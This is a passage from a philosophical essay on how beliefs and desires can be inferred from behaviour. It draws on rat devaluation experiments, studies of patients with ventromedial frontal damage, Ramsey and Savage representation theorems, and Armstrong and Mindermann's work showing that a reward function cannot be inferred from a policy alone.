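It is less clear how much practice this takes, and what has to be practised. Adams found that rats also became insensitive to the reward's loss of value if they had made few rewarded presses but received many free pellets, so repeating the act can't be the whole cause. Other researchers trained rats on several acts and several rewards, and the rats stayed sensitive to value however long the training went on. The way an act earns its reward may matter too. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time, so faster pressing gains little. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez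 and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that overtrained rats on ratio schedules still pressed for the sake of the outcome, and that this goal-directed control appeared to grow stronger with time.

A rat can also fail the desire test because the experimenter has not changed its desire. Heyes and Dickinson mention rats that had worked for sugar solution when hungry. When thirsty, they worked differently only if they had already tried the rewards while thirsty. Similarly, in several experiments, rats that had been ill once after drinking sugar solution pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again since. Until then, they apparently hadn't found out that they no longer liked it.

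Balleine and colleagues showed that this depends on how close the act is to the reward. To get the solution, their rats had to perform two acts in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After a single illness, the rats did less of the second act straight away, but cut back on the first only if they had tasted the solution again. An experimenter who tested only the first act and skipped the tasting might have concluded that no desire guided it.

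Researchers have probably made a mistake of this kind about people. In one well-known study, volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, ate one snack until they were sick of it, and then had another chance to press. Those with three days of practice kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day pressed less for it. The volunteers with more practice seemed to have formed habits, as the rats had. But later attempts to repeat the result failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failures to produce habits by long training, some of them attempts to repeat this study.

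Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that the volunteers received their snacks at the end of the experiment and did not have to eat them right away, so someone who was full of crisps may still have wanted a bag to take home. They used money instead, and then made one of the two outcomes cost the participants money. Of 107 students, 55 practised for one day and 52 for three. The amount of practice made no difference, and most of the students responded as people pursuing a goal would. Students who had misunderstood the instructions about the change were more likely to keep pressing for the outcome that now cost them money.

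The belief test had the same result in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), which reports three experiments. When pressing a key began to make a reward less likely, people with three days of practice cut down on pressing just as much as people with less practice. People surely have habits, but a few days of pressing keys may not create strong ones, or people may be able to override them when they have time to think.

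In the snack experiments, the researchers thought that volunteers who had eaten their fill no longer wanted the snack, so when the pressing continued, they concluded that no desire explained it. They had evidence apart from the pressing, since the volunteers rated the snack as less pleasant after eating. But a lower average rating does not show that each person had stopped wanting the snack, let alone stopped wanting it for later.

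### The food trucks

Outside the laboratory, people can rarely change what someone else wants, so they watch the person and consider what that person can see. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch to study how people infer beliefs and desires in this way.

Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit a student's campus, which has only two parking spots for them. From where he starts, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, turns back, and eats at the Korean truck. Most people who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, even though that truck never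 appears.

He turned back for Korean food when he could have had Lebanese, so he prefers Korean to Lebanese. But Korean can't be his favourite, or he would have stopped at the first truck, so his favourite must be Mexican. He must also have thought there was a fair chance of finding it. Suppose a Mexican lunch is worth 10 to him, a Korean lunch 6, and the extra walk −1. If his credence that the Mexican truck is round the corner is *p*, going to look raises the expected value of his lunch by 4*p*, which outweighs the walk only if *p* is above 0.25.

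The psychologists' model does this in a general way. It considers many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs, and works out how likely a roughly rational student with each combination would be to take the path he took, given what he could see at each step. It then applies Bayes's rule, by which the probability of a combination, given the path, is proportional to

P(path, given the beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires).

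The second factor is how probable the combination was before he set off.

Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler model, in which the student always knows where the trucks are, had correlations of only 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs. So people seem to work out belief and desire together, and to use the building as evidence of what the student did not know.

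The experiment shows how people attribute beliefs and desires, but not whether they do it correctly, because the cartoon student has no real favourite food. The model also assumes that he is out for lunch, would rather not walk further than he has to, and chooses fairly sensibly. If he was just out for a walk, his path is little evidence that he wanted Mexican food. With a real student, we could test the attribution by watching where he goes when all the trucks are in plain view. If he walks past the Mexican truck to the Korean one, we were probably wrong to think he preferred Mexican food.

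### Why more behaviour is enough

A sceptic could object that we have only replaced one piece of behaviour with several. We say that a rat presses less because it no longer wants the pellets, and our evidence is that it left some in the dish. But leaving pellets is behaviour too, and we have to assume things about what the rat believes and wants to read it as dislike.

Some of the evidence for an agent's beliefs and desires comes from its history, body or surroundings rather than its behaviour. Examples include how many pellets a rat has earned, whether it has been ill, how long a student has gone without lunch, and what a building blocks from his view. Most of the other evidence is behaviour.

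We have evidence for the rats' desire apart from the act it is supposed to explain, and the charge of emptiness was only that we had none. The illness and the uneaten pellets came before the test, and from them we could predict that the rats would press less. The prediction could have been false, and it was false for the rats that had earned 500 pellets.

We can also check our interpretation of the uneaten pellets. If the rat refuses all food, it may be ill, and if it eats everything except the pellets, it probably dislikes them. This check relies on further assumptions, which we could also test. We never reach evidence that needs no interpretation, but neither does a physicist checking a thermometer.

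As a sceptic may point out, we can always save a favourite attribution by changing another one, but under Bennett's constraints the change commits us to further predictions. If we say that the rat still wants the pellets but has forgotten what the lever does, it should also press less for a different food that the lever used to bring. Sometimes two accounts will survive every check we can think of, and Bennett agrees with Dennett that there may then be no fact about which is correct. This limits what we can know about an agent, but neither account is empty, because each still rules out a great deal that the animal might have done.

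## Judgement without motivation, and minds that do not act

Experimenters can make a rat stop wanting sucrose pellets without changing what it knows about the lever. Nobody could ethically do the same to a person's concern for morality, but some brain injuries may have done it. After damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, people often behave irresponsibly but can still say what they ought to do. If they believe what they say and it doesn't motivate them at all, their judgements are not besires.

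### The patient EVR

The best-known modern patient, known as EVR, was a successful professional, a married father of two and an example to his younger siblings. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour and part of his frontal lobes. He then put money into disastrous ventures, divorced twice and could not keep a paid job. He might take two hours to get ready for work, or spend hours deciding where to eat, driving round the restaurants to see how busy they were.

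EVR remained intelligent after his operation. Kashi (2012), in *脳神経科学のメタ倫理学的含意*, a Japanese paper on what neuroscience implies for ethical theory, reports that EVR's verbal IQ was 120 two years after the operation and 125 after six, and that his memory score was 143, where the average is 100. On a test of moral reasoning, he reached a level that only about 11% of men reach. When interviewers asked him whether a man with three hungry children did right to steal food, EVR said no, because the food wasn't the man's and he could have asked for some or begged.

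Adina Roskies argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that such patients refute internalism, at least in any form strong enough to be interesting. She attacked the claim that anyone who believes it is right to do something in certain circumstances has some motivation to do it in those circumstances. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, self-interest can still override this motivation, so EVR's bad conduct is not enough to refute the claim. He is a counterexample only if he judged that he ought to act and had no inclination to do so.

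Roskies's evidence that the patients lacked motivation came partly from skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes a person sweat slightly. In *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) found that patients had abnormal bodily responses to socially meaningful stimuli but normal responses to a loud noise. In a later experiment, 7 patients and 12 healthy people played a card game for rewards and penalties. Both groups showed skin responses after drawing a card, but only the healthy players began to show them before drawing, as if they anticipated the result.

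Roskies also argued that the patients still had some motivation. They looked for food when hungry, seemed to want company and hoped to make money. Their answers to moral questions matched other people's, which suggested that their moral beliefs were intact. Roskies concluded that the besire theory is no more defensible than other forms of internalism.

### Cholbi's reply

In 2006 the philosopher Michael Cholbi replied that we lack good evidence that the patients have these moral beliefs. He accepted that they understand moral words, and he did not think they were only reporting what other people call wrong. But he pointed out that someone can reason well from a claim without believing it. For example, people who think slavery is unjust can still see that if it were just, buying and selling slaves would be too. So a patient's skill at moral reasoning may show only that he believes if-then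 statements like this one.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that nobody could answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" from such conditional statements alone. A patient who says yes must also accept an unconditional claim, such as that enslaving people is wrong. Cholbi suggested that the patient may merely suppose this claim, but then we need to know why an injury would turn someone's moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

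A believer in besires has a similar difficulty if she says, as she might say of the depressed man, that EVR lost his besires and acquired plain beliefs in their place. Roskies thinks that he kept the beliefs he had, and compares him with people whose damaged hippocampus prevents them from forming new memories of facts and events. We don't doubt that they still believe what they remember from before the injury. On Roskies's account, people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. In adults, damage to this area cuts a pathway that normally leads from thinking about a moral claim to emotion and motivation.

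Roskies's account predicts that damage in infancy will affect moral understanding too. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults who suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly, as EVR did, but unlike him they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. This contrast fits the prediction, though the study had only two patients.

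Cholbi also argued that a person believes something only if he behaves as believers in it characteristically do. The patients' words suggest that they have moral beliefs, but their conduct and lack of feeling suggest otherwise, and he saw no reason to trust the words more. Roskies replied that if "characteristically" means "always", Cholbi has assumed the internalism he set out to defend, much like those who say that an unmotivated person never fully believed. If it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions. She added that their missing emotion, motivation and action are not separate pieces of evidence against belief, since one broken pathway would account for them all.

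Cholbi's remaining argument was that the patients are bad at judging other people's minds, so we should be wary of what they tell us about their own. But the test they failed was on recognising social blunders, which requires seeing how a tactless remark makes someone feel. They passed the usual test of understanding that someone else has a false belief. Roskies also noted that both sides of the dispute rely on the patients' own reports, which provide much of the evidence that they feel little emotion.

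Roskies has the stronger argument. Cholbi was right to ask for evidence that does not assume Roskies is correct, but the patients' answers to varied questions and what they knew before they were injured provide it. The evidence that they lack motivation is weaker.

### Were the patients unmoved?

The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine pointed out that the skin-conductance experiments did not ask anyone for a moral judgement. One used a gambling game, and the other showed people disturbing pictures. The patients' skin did respond when the experimenters asked them whether they liked the pictures. According to Kashi, Roskies conceded that her use of these experiments was flawed. Yang, in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, doubts that skin conductance measures motivation. This doubt seems reasonable, since a nurse may calmly get up to help a patient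 without sweating.

Kennett and Fine also objected that the interviews concerned imaginary people. Internalism is about what a person thinks he himself ought to do, and EVR's opinion of a hungry thief is not an opinion about what EVR should do. Roskies later cited studies in which patients imagined themselves in the situation and gave much the same answers as other people. But Kashi finds no evidence of a patient who judged, in a real situation, that he ought to do something and was then unmoved. Such evidence matters particularly for besires, because McDowell and his followers think motivation comes with seeing a particular situation correctly, which a person may fail to do even if he gives excellent answers in an interview.

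EVR's trouble may also have been with deciding rather than with caring. A man who spends hours choosing a restaurant presumably wants dinner. If EVR reached the office late because he took two hours to dress, he may still have cared about being on time.

Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, observes that these patients neglect their own interests as well as their duties. Jasser suggests that internalism should concern what a person thinks she ought to do all things considered, whether for moral, prudential or other reasons, and that the patients are then not clear counterexamples. But a patient who judged that he ought, all things considered, to stay out of a risky business, and had no inclination to stay out, would refute this wider thesis too. Roskies quotes a report that half of the patients in the gambling game worked out which choices were good and still chose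 badly. They might still have had some inclination to choose well that was too weak to prevail.

Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, offers an explanation of this kind. On this account, when patients deliberate about what to do, they form weaker judgements than other people about what they ought to do. These judgements therefore motivate them less, and they act on their desire for larger and quicker rewards. There is some independent evidence that the patients' moral judgements are not entirely normal. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, found that patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more permissible than other people did. But this difference in what patients judge does not show that they judge it less firmly, as Leary's explanation requires.

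Newer experiments measure motivation more directly. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues let people choose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle hard for up to ten. The credits were worth money, and half the time they went to a stranger. The 25 patients with damage to this region earned 27% fewer credits for the stranger than 40 healthy people did, but about as many for themselves. Damage to one part of the region was even associated with greater willingness to help than damage elsewhere in the brain. So the patients' loss of motivation does seem selective, as Roskies thought, but it was far from total.

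*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, by Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), found no loss of a related kind of motivation. Before seeing each photograph of a refugee child, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose to focus on feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. These differences were not significant. The researchers caution that the patients might behave differently in everyday life.

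### What would settle the dispute

Neither of these experiments asked people what they thought they ought to do. Suppose researchers repeated the squeezing task and asked before each choice how sure the participant was that he ought to work for the stranger. On some trials the stranger is behind with her rent, and on others she has said she doesn't need the money. Healthy people might be 90% sure when she is behind with her rent and work 80% of the time, and be 10% sure when she doesn't need the money and work 30% of the time.

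If the patients were just as sure as the healthy people in each situation but worked 30% of the time in both, their judgements would seem to make no difference to what they did. That would favour Roskies, especially if the patients also showed no sign of reluctance when they chose to rest. If instead they were only 50% sure in the first situation and worked 55% of the time, Leary's explanation would look better.

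To answer Cholbi, the researchers would also need to test whether the patients believed what they said. They could ask whether someone else in the patient's position ought to work, whether it would be fair to blame a person who rested, and whether the answer changes if the stranger is rich. *Psychopathy and internalism* (2020) recommends looking for a criterion of moral judgement that does not assume either side is right. By the criterion it favours, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. The same might be true of some patients with brain damage, who would then not be clear counterexamples to internalism.

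Even a clear result for Roskies would count against some of her opponents more than others. In *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, May (2013) distinguishes the claim that moral beliefs contain motivation from the claim that they can produce it. Someone who thinks moral judgements are besires makes the first claim, and a patient with the belief but no motivation would refute it if it is meant to cover all moral judgements. May makes the second claim, and could say that the belief produces a desire in healthy people but the injury prevents this, as a cut wire stops a switch from turning on a light.

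### Following commands without moving

EVR could move and speak, so people could compare what he said with what he did. Some patients with severe brain injuries neither speak nor move in response to requests. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a road accident five months earlier. She was awake at times but gave no sign of awareness. They put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then to rest. At other times they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. The tennis request increased activity in an area involved in planning movements, and the request about her home increased activity in areas involved in finding one's way. The same happened in healthy volunteers.

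The word "tennis" may have set off the activity automatically. Owen's group replied that the activity lasted until they told her to rest, longer than they would expect from a reaction to a word. A 2010 study by Martin Monti and colleagues gave better evidence. They asked a man questions about his family, such as whether he had any brothers, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other. The signal to reply was only the word "answer", so no mention of tennis or houses could have produced the difference in his brain activity. He answered five of six questions correctly and gave no readable reply to the sixth. But only 5 of the 54 patients in the study could control their brain activity on request.

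*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), by Yelena Bodien and colleagues, is a much larger study, covering 353 people at six centres. The researchers used scanners, scalp electrodes, or both to look for brain activity that followed instructions, such as to imagine moving a hand. Of the 241 people who had shown no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed such activity.

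To respond, a patient has to understand the instruction, keep it in mind and go along with it. So the brain activity is evidence of some willingness as well as understanding, though we can't tell from it whether she wants to please the doctors, prove that she is awake or relieve her boredom. A patient who does not respond may not have understood, or she may be asleep, tired or unwilling. The test misses many people who do understand. Of 112 people who could visibly follow commands, only 43 (38%) passed it.

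These patients refute the view that a mind must show itself in bodily movement. They are less of a problem for the view that ties beliefs and desires to dispositions to act, because imagining tennis on request is something the patient does, and she might well squeeze a hand on request if she could move hers. The scans are also informative only because researchers know what the same brain activity means in volunteers who can say what they were imagining.

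### Putnam's super-Spartans

Philosophers have imagined minds with much weaker connections to action. Hilary Putnam, in his early 1960s essay "Brains and Behavior", described a community of "super-Spartans", who feel pain and dislike it but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They will admit to being in pain, but in a calm and pleasant voice. Putnam then imagined people who won't even admit that they know what pain is. After millions of years, their children are born with the same ideals and never cry either. If such people could be in pain, then pain is not the same thing as a tendency to show it. Putnam compared pain to a disease, which causes symptoms but is not made up of them.

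Someone who ties pain to dispositions can reply that these people are disposed to cry out but that a stronger desire suppresses the disposition. Putnam says they keep quiet because of their ideals, so they would presumably scream if they gave those ideals up. Suppose also that one of them has to take one of two equally good medicines, knows which one will hurt, and is certain that nobody will ever find out which she took. If she would choose the painless one, her dislike of pain still disposes her to act. If she wouldn't, and would make no effort to avoid pain in any other circumstances, it is harder to say what her dislike consists in, except that the pain feels bad to her.

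The case therefore works well against identifying pain with open displays of it, but less well against the view that a desire to be free of pain disposes people to avoid it, because Putnam's people also have a powerful competing desire.

### Strawson's Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's example in *Mental Reality* (1994) has no competing desire. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and can't move. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and take a great interest in the local weather. One of them may want the sun to come out and feel disappointed when it doesn't, but they have no disposition to act or even to try. Strawson thinks such creatures are possible, and concludes that wanting something can't be a disposition to bring it about.

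As Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, giving them limbs would not be enough to make them act. We would also have to add whatever makes a creature use its limbs to get what it wants, and the disposition to act would then be new. A lump of sugar sealed in plastic, by contrast, is already soluble, because nothing about the sugar itself has to change before it will dissolve. Similarly, a Weather Watcher would seem to have had the disposition all along if adding arms alone were enough to make it pull a leaf out of its sunlight.

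A defender of the link between desire and action can say that the Weather Watchers have only wishes. People too can wish for things they don't know how to bring about, such as better weather on a wedding day. But wedding guests would usually press a button that stopped the rain if they had one, and a Weather Watcher would not. If we call its state a wish merely because it doesn't dispose the creature to act, we protect the theory only by relabelling the state.

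A better answer is to broaden the dispositions that make up a desire. A Weather Watcher that wants sunshine is disposed to be pleased when the clouds part, to keep thinking about the clouds and to feel let down by rain. Sinhababu counts such effects on feeling and attention among the signs of desire in people. On this view, desire is still tied to dispositions, but not every desire disposes its owner to act. A Humean can still say that desires are what move people when they do act.

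We may never be able to discover what a Weather Watcher wants, but that would not show that it wants nothing. We might find that the part of its brain that is active under a clear sky resembles the part that is active in people when they are pleased. But no Weather Watcher could confirm that it was pleased, the way the healthy volunteers confirmed what they were imagining during the tennis scans.

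### The monk without preferences

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe the opposite kind of mind in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). A Zen monk looking at a mountain view has credences about it. He is confident that Mount Everest is across the valley and that K2 is not. But he is indifferent among all things, so he does not prefer winning a bet to losing it. If such a monk is possible, then theories that equate having a credence with having certain preferences among bets are wrong. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it in terms of something else.

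Someone who ties credences to choices could deny that anyone is so indifferent. A monk who sits on a mat rather than on the stones seems to prefer the mat, and if he answers our questions truthfully, he seems to prefer telling the truth. Eriksson and Hájek need a monk unlike any real one. But he only has to be possible, because their target is a claim about what a credence is, and a single possible exception would refute it.

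Another answer is that the monk would bet in a certain way if he came to care about money. On this view, his credence of, for example, 0.8 that it will rain is a disposition he never exercises. But giving him the desire might change the credence. A man who starts to worry about his money may also start to worry about the weather, and his bets would then reflect his new credence rather than the one he had while he was indifferent.

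The answer that seems most promising relies on what credences do in people generally. On a view like Lewis's, a state can count as a credence of 0.8 because states of that kind usually guide people's choices in a certain way, even if this one guides none of the monk's. This links credence to action without requiring everyone with a credence to have preferences. It also allows evidence about the monk that does not come from his choices. If he has lived in the valley for 40 years and can see black clouds over the pass, he probably expects rain, and a dry afternoon would probably surprise him. But we could hardly tell from this evidence whether his credence was 0.8 or 0.7.

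## Why many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same choices

If a monk is indifferent among all things, we can't infer his credences from his choices. Most people care whether they win a bet, so we can learn something about their beliefs from the bets they accept. We learn little from a single choice, such as a man's getting up to look for a beer. But if we knew every choice he would make between any options we could offer him, we might expect this to settle what he believes and wants, and some well-known theorems seem to prove that it does.

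### From preferences to credences

In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure a person's credences and utilities using only her preferences. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, thinks that in many ways nobody has found a better solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. Suppose Nora would like a concert ticket. In simplified form, Ramsey's method has three steps:

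1. Find an event that she thinks as likely as not. If she doesn't care how a coin lands, and doesn't mind whether she gets the ticket on heads or on tails, her credence in heads is 1/2.
2. Use the coin to measure how much she values other things. Count the ticket as 1 and nothing as 0. If she would as soon have a book for certain as the ticket on heads, the book is worth 0.5. If she would as soon have a scarf for certain as the book on heads, the scarf is worth 0.25.
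3. Use these values to measure her other credences. If she would as soon have the scarf for certain as the ticket if her train is late, her credence that it will be late is 0.25.

A representation theorem makes this idea general. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954. Such theorems show that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, there is just one set of credences and one set of utilities on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility (Meacham and Weisberg 2011, *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*). The utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, much as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. One of the rules is that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. Another is that her choice between two options should not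 depend on what they have in common. If two lottery tickets both pay £5 on Mondays, her choice between them should depend only on what they pay on other days.

### When a pound is worth less in the rain

Suppose Nora obeys all the rules and is indifferent between £1 if it rains tomorrow and £1 if it is dry. If £1 is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks rain is as likely as not. But if she spends her money at an open-air market that mostly shuts when it rains, £1 might be worth only a third as much to her on a wet day, and her credence in rain would then be 3/4. If she instead needs the money for a bus when it rains, £1 might be worth three times as much on a wet day, and her credence would be 1/4.

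| Credence in rain | Value of £1 if wet | Value of £1 if dry | Expected value of "£1 if it rains" | Expected value of "£1 if it is dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 | 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 |

Offering her more bets on the weather does not help us decide which row is correct. Suppose we offer her £1 if it rains or 80p if it is dry, and 80p is worth 0.8 times as much to her as £1. She takes the first bet whichever row is correct. Expected utility depends only on credence multiplied by value, so her choices stay the same if we multiply her credence in each kind of weather by a positive number and divide the value of everything she might get in that weather by the same number, as long as the new credences add up to 1. To get from the first row to the second, we multiply her credence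 in rain by 1.5 and halve her credence in dry weather. £1 is then worth 2/3 on a wet day and 2 on a dry day. The second value is three times the first, as in the second row, so only the unit differs. By the same method, we can give her any credence in rain between 0 and 1 without changing any of her choices.

Savage's theorem selects the first row only because it excludes utilities that vary with the weather. Nora obeys his rule that she must rank prizes in the same order whatever happens, since she prefers £2 to £1 in any weather. But no rule requires the second pound to matter as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Meacham and Weisberg note that standard theorems like Savage's can't correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on circumstances, and that real people are arguably like this. For example, a man with no family may be unwilling to pay anything for a ticket that wins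 £1,000 if he dies tonight, but we would be wrong to conclude that he is certain he will survive.

The credence we infer from a person's choices depends on which prize we assume is worth the same to him whatever happens. Suppose a trader is indifferent between £1 if a certain party wins an election and £1 if it loses. He knows that £1 will buy €1 if it wins and €1.50 if it loses. If a pound is worth the same to him either way, his credence that the party will win is 1/2. But he is also indifferent between €1 if the party wins and €1.50 if it loses. If a euro is instead worth the same to him either way, his credence *c* must satisfy *c* × 1 = (1 − *c*) × 1.5, so *c* is 0.6. To decide between these answers, we need to know something about what he wants, such as whether he wants to spend the money in London or in Paris.

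We can often find this out. If Nora does all her shopping at the open-air market and has just heard a forecast that gives a 3/4 chance of rain, the second row of the table is more likely than the first. But this evidence comes from her habits and what she has heard, and her choices between the two bets would have been the same without it.

### Are the credences real?

Even if £1 is always worth the same to Nora, she may not have the credences that the theorem assigns to her. The theorem proves only that her preferences are the same as those of someone who has those credences and maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, but representing it that way doesn't make it human. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise observes that these theorems give us no reason to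 think that a probability function we construct from preferences must match a person's degrees of belief.

Meacham and Weisberg use Sherlock Holmes to show that the credences and utilities a representation theorem assigns to someone can differ from the ones he has. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers a different plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow. One might object that nobody could be in such a state, because wanting to endanger someone involves some tendency to prefer doing so. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem doesn't include this assumption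 about how desires and preferences are related.

The theorem's uniqueness is also narrower than it first appears. It gives Nora only one set of *probabilities*, but she could have degrees of belief that are not probabilities and combine them with her utilities by some other rule. Meacham and Weisberg replace any probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, so 1/2 becomes 0, 3/4 becomes 2, and 0.9 becomes 8. The new numbers keep everything in the same order of likelihood, and with a suitable rule they lead to the same choices.

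The philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed in 2000 that such sets of numbers are different ways of describing one state of mind. On his view, only what they have in common is real. It can be a fact that Nora thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it three times as likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this leaves out facts we need in order to explain what people do. You would hardly pause before choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush's being an alien. You would think longer about whether to stake it on Bush's being an alien or on Dick Cheney's being one. The size of the difference in credence seems to explain why one choice takes longer than the other. Zynda's view also rules out saying that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

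Zynda's proposal would not solve the problem about the rain either. If Nora's credence in rain is 1/2, she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and if it is 3/4, she thinks rain is more likely. These two states differ even in how she ranks the possibilities, so if only what they have in common were real, there would be no fact about whether she thinks rain is more likely than dry weather.

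Meacham and Weisberg conclude that we can't use representation theorems to say what credences and utilities are. They prefer to treat both as theoretical notions that developed from the ordinary ideas of confidence and desire, and they think we need psychology to learn more about them. Psychologists have found that people often break the rules the theorems require. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could still say that a shopper maximises her utility if we counted every such impulse as part of her utilities, but that would only restate what she chose.

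Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, asks how representation theorems can be consistent with Lewis's view that an agent's evidence and choices always leave her beliefs and desires undetermined. Elliott thinks that Lewis was right, and that the theorems don't conflict with his view because they describe choices differently. To apply Savage's theorem, we need to know, for example, that Nora prefers the ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Lewis describes behaviour as bodily movement, which lets us report only that her hand went to the ticket on the left. To know which bet she chose, we also have to know what she thought was printed on the ticket.

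### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they want a machine to work out what a person is trying to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The reward function represents the person's goal by assigning a number to each situation or act. A program that has inferred how much drivers care about speed, safety and comfort might then drive well on roads where it has never seen anyone drive. Researchers represent the behaviour as a policy, a rule that specifies what the person does in each situation.

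In a 2000 paper that introduced algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. If nothing matters to a driver, every way of driving is equally good for her. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention two other ambiguities that are less serious. The first is that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the best policy. But it doesn't change how the person ranks the possibilities either. The second is that two goals can explain someone's behaviour equally well in one environment, though we can often separate them by watching her in another. For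 example, a driver who takes the motorway may want to save time or may dislike traffic lights, and we can see what she does when the motorway is jammed. In principle, watching her in enough environments solves this second problem, provided that she always does what is best for her own goals. People often don't, which makes the ambiguity much worse.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A person's cleverness, biases and bad habits all belong to the planner. The task is to find both the reward function and the planner when we can observe only the policy.

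Suppose Ines takes the bus to work when it is wet and walks when it is dry. A natural explanation is that she wants to stay dry, which is worth 2 to her, and to save the fare, which is worth 1. On a wet day, the bus is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and walking is worth 0. On a dry day, the bus is worth 1 and walking is worth 2. A rational planner, which picks the act with the highest reward, would therefore produce her policy, but two very different pairs of planner and reward function would produce the same policy.

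| Planner | Bus, wet day | Walk, wet day | Bus, dry day | Walk, dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (picks the highest reward) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Perverse (picks the lowest reward) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Fixed (bus when wet, walk when dry, whatever the rewards) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Ines wants to get wet and to spend money on fares, but always does the opposite of what would serve her goals. In the third, nothing matters to her, and her planner would produce the same behaviour even if something did.

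The fixed planner is enough to prove Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. We could fill the last row with any numbers, so that Ines wanted to be late or to be eaten by wolves, and her policy would be the same. Gathering more data on her behaviour won't help us find out what she wants, because the theorem holds even if we know what she would do in every situation.

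The perverse planner matters if we want to build a machine that helps Ines, because a machine that accepts the first row will try to keep her dry, while one that accepts the second will try to get her soaked. Armstrong and Mindermann define a policy's "regret" as how much worse it does than the best policy, measured by the person's true reward function. They apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if we know nothing about the true reward function, any policy the machine follows will have at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function.

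Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The two arguments have the same structure, because in each the conclusion doesn't follow unless we add a premise of a different kind. The comparison does seem loose in one respect, since what Ines wants is a fact about her and not a claim about what ought to happen.

### Why simpler hypotheses do not help

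When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a pair is by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description of it. They found, surprisingly, that preferring short programs does not get rid of the bad pairs.

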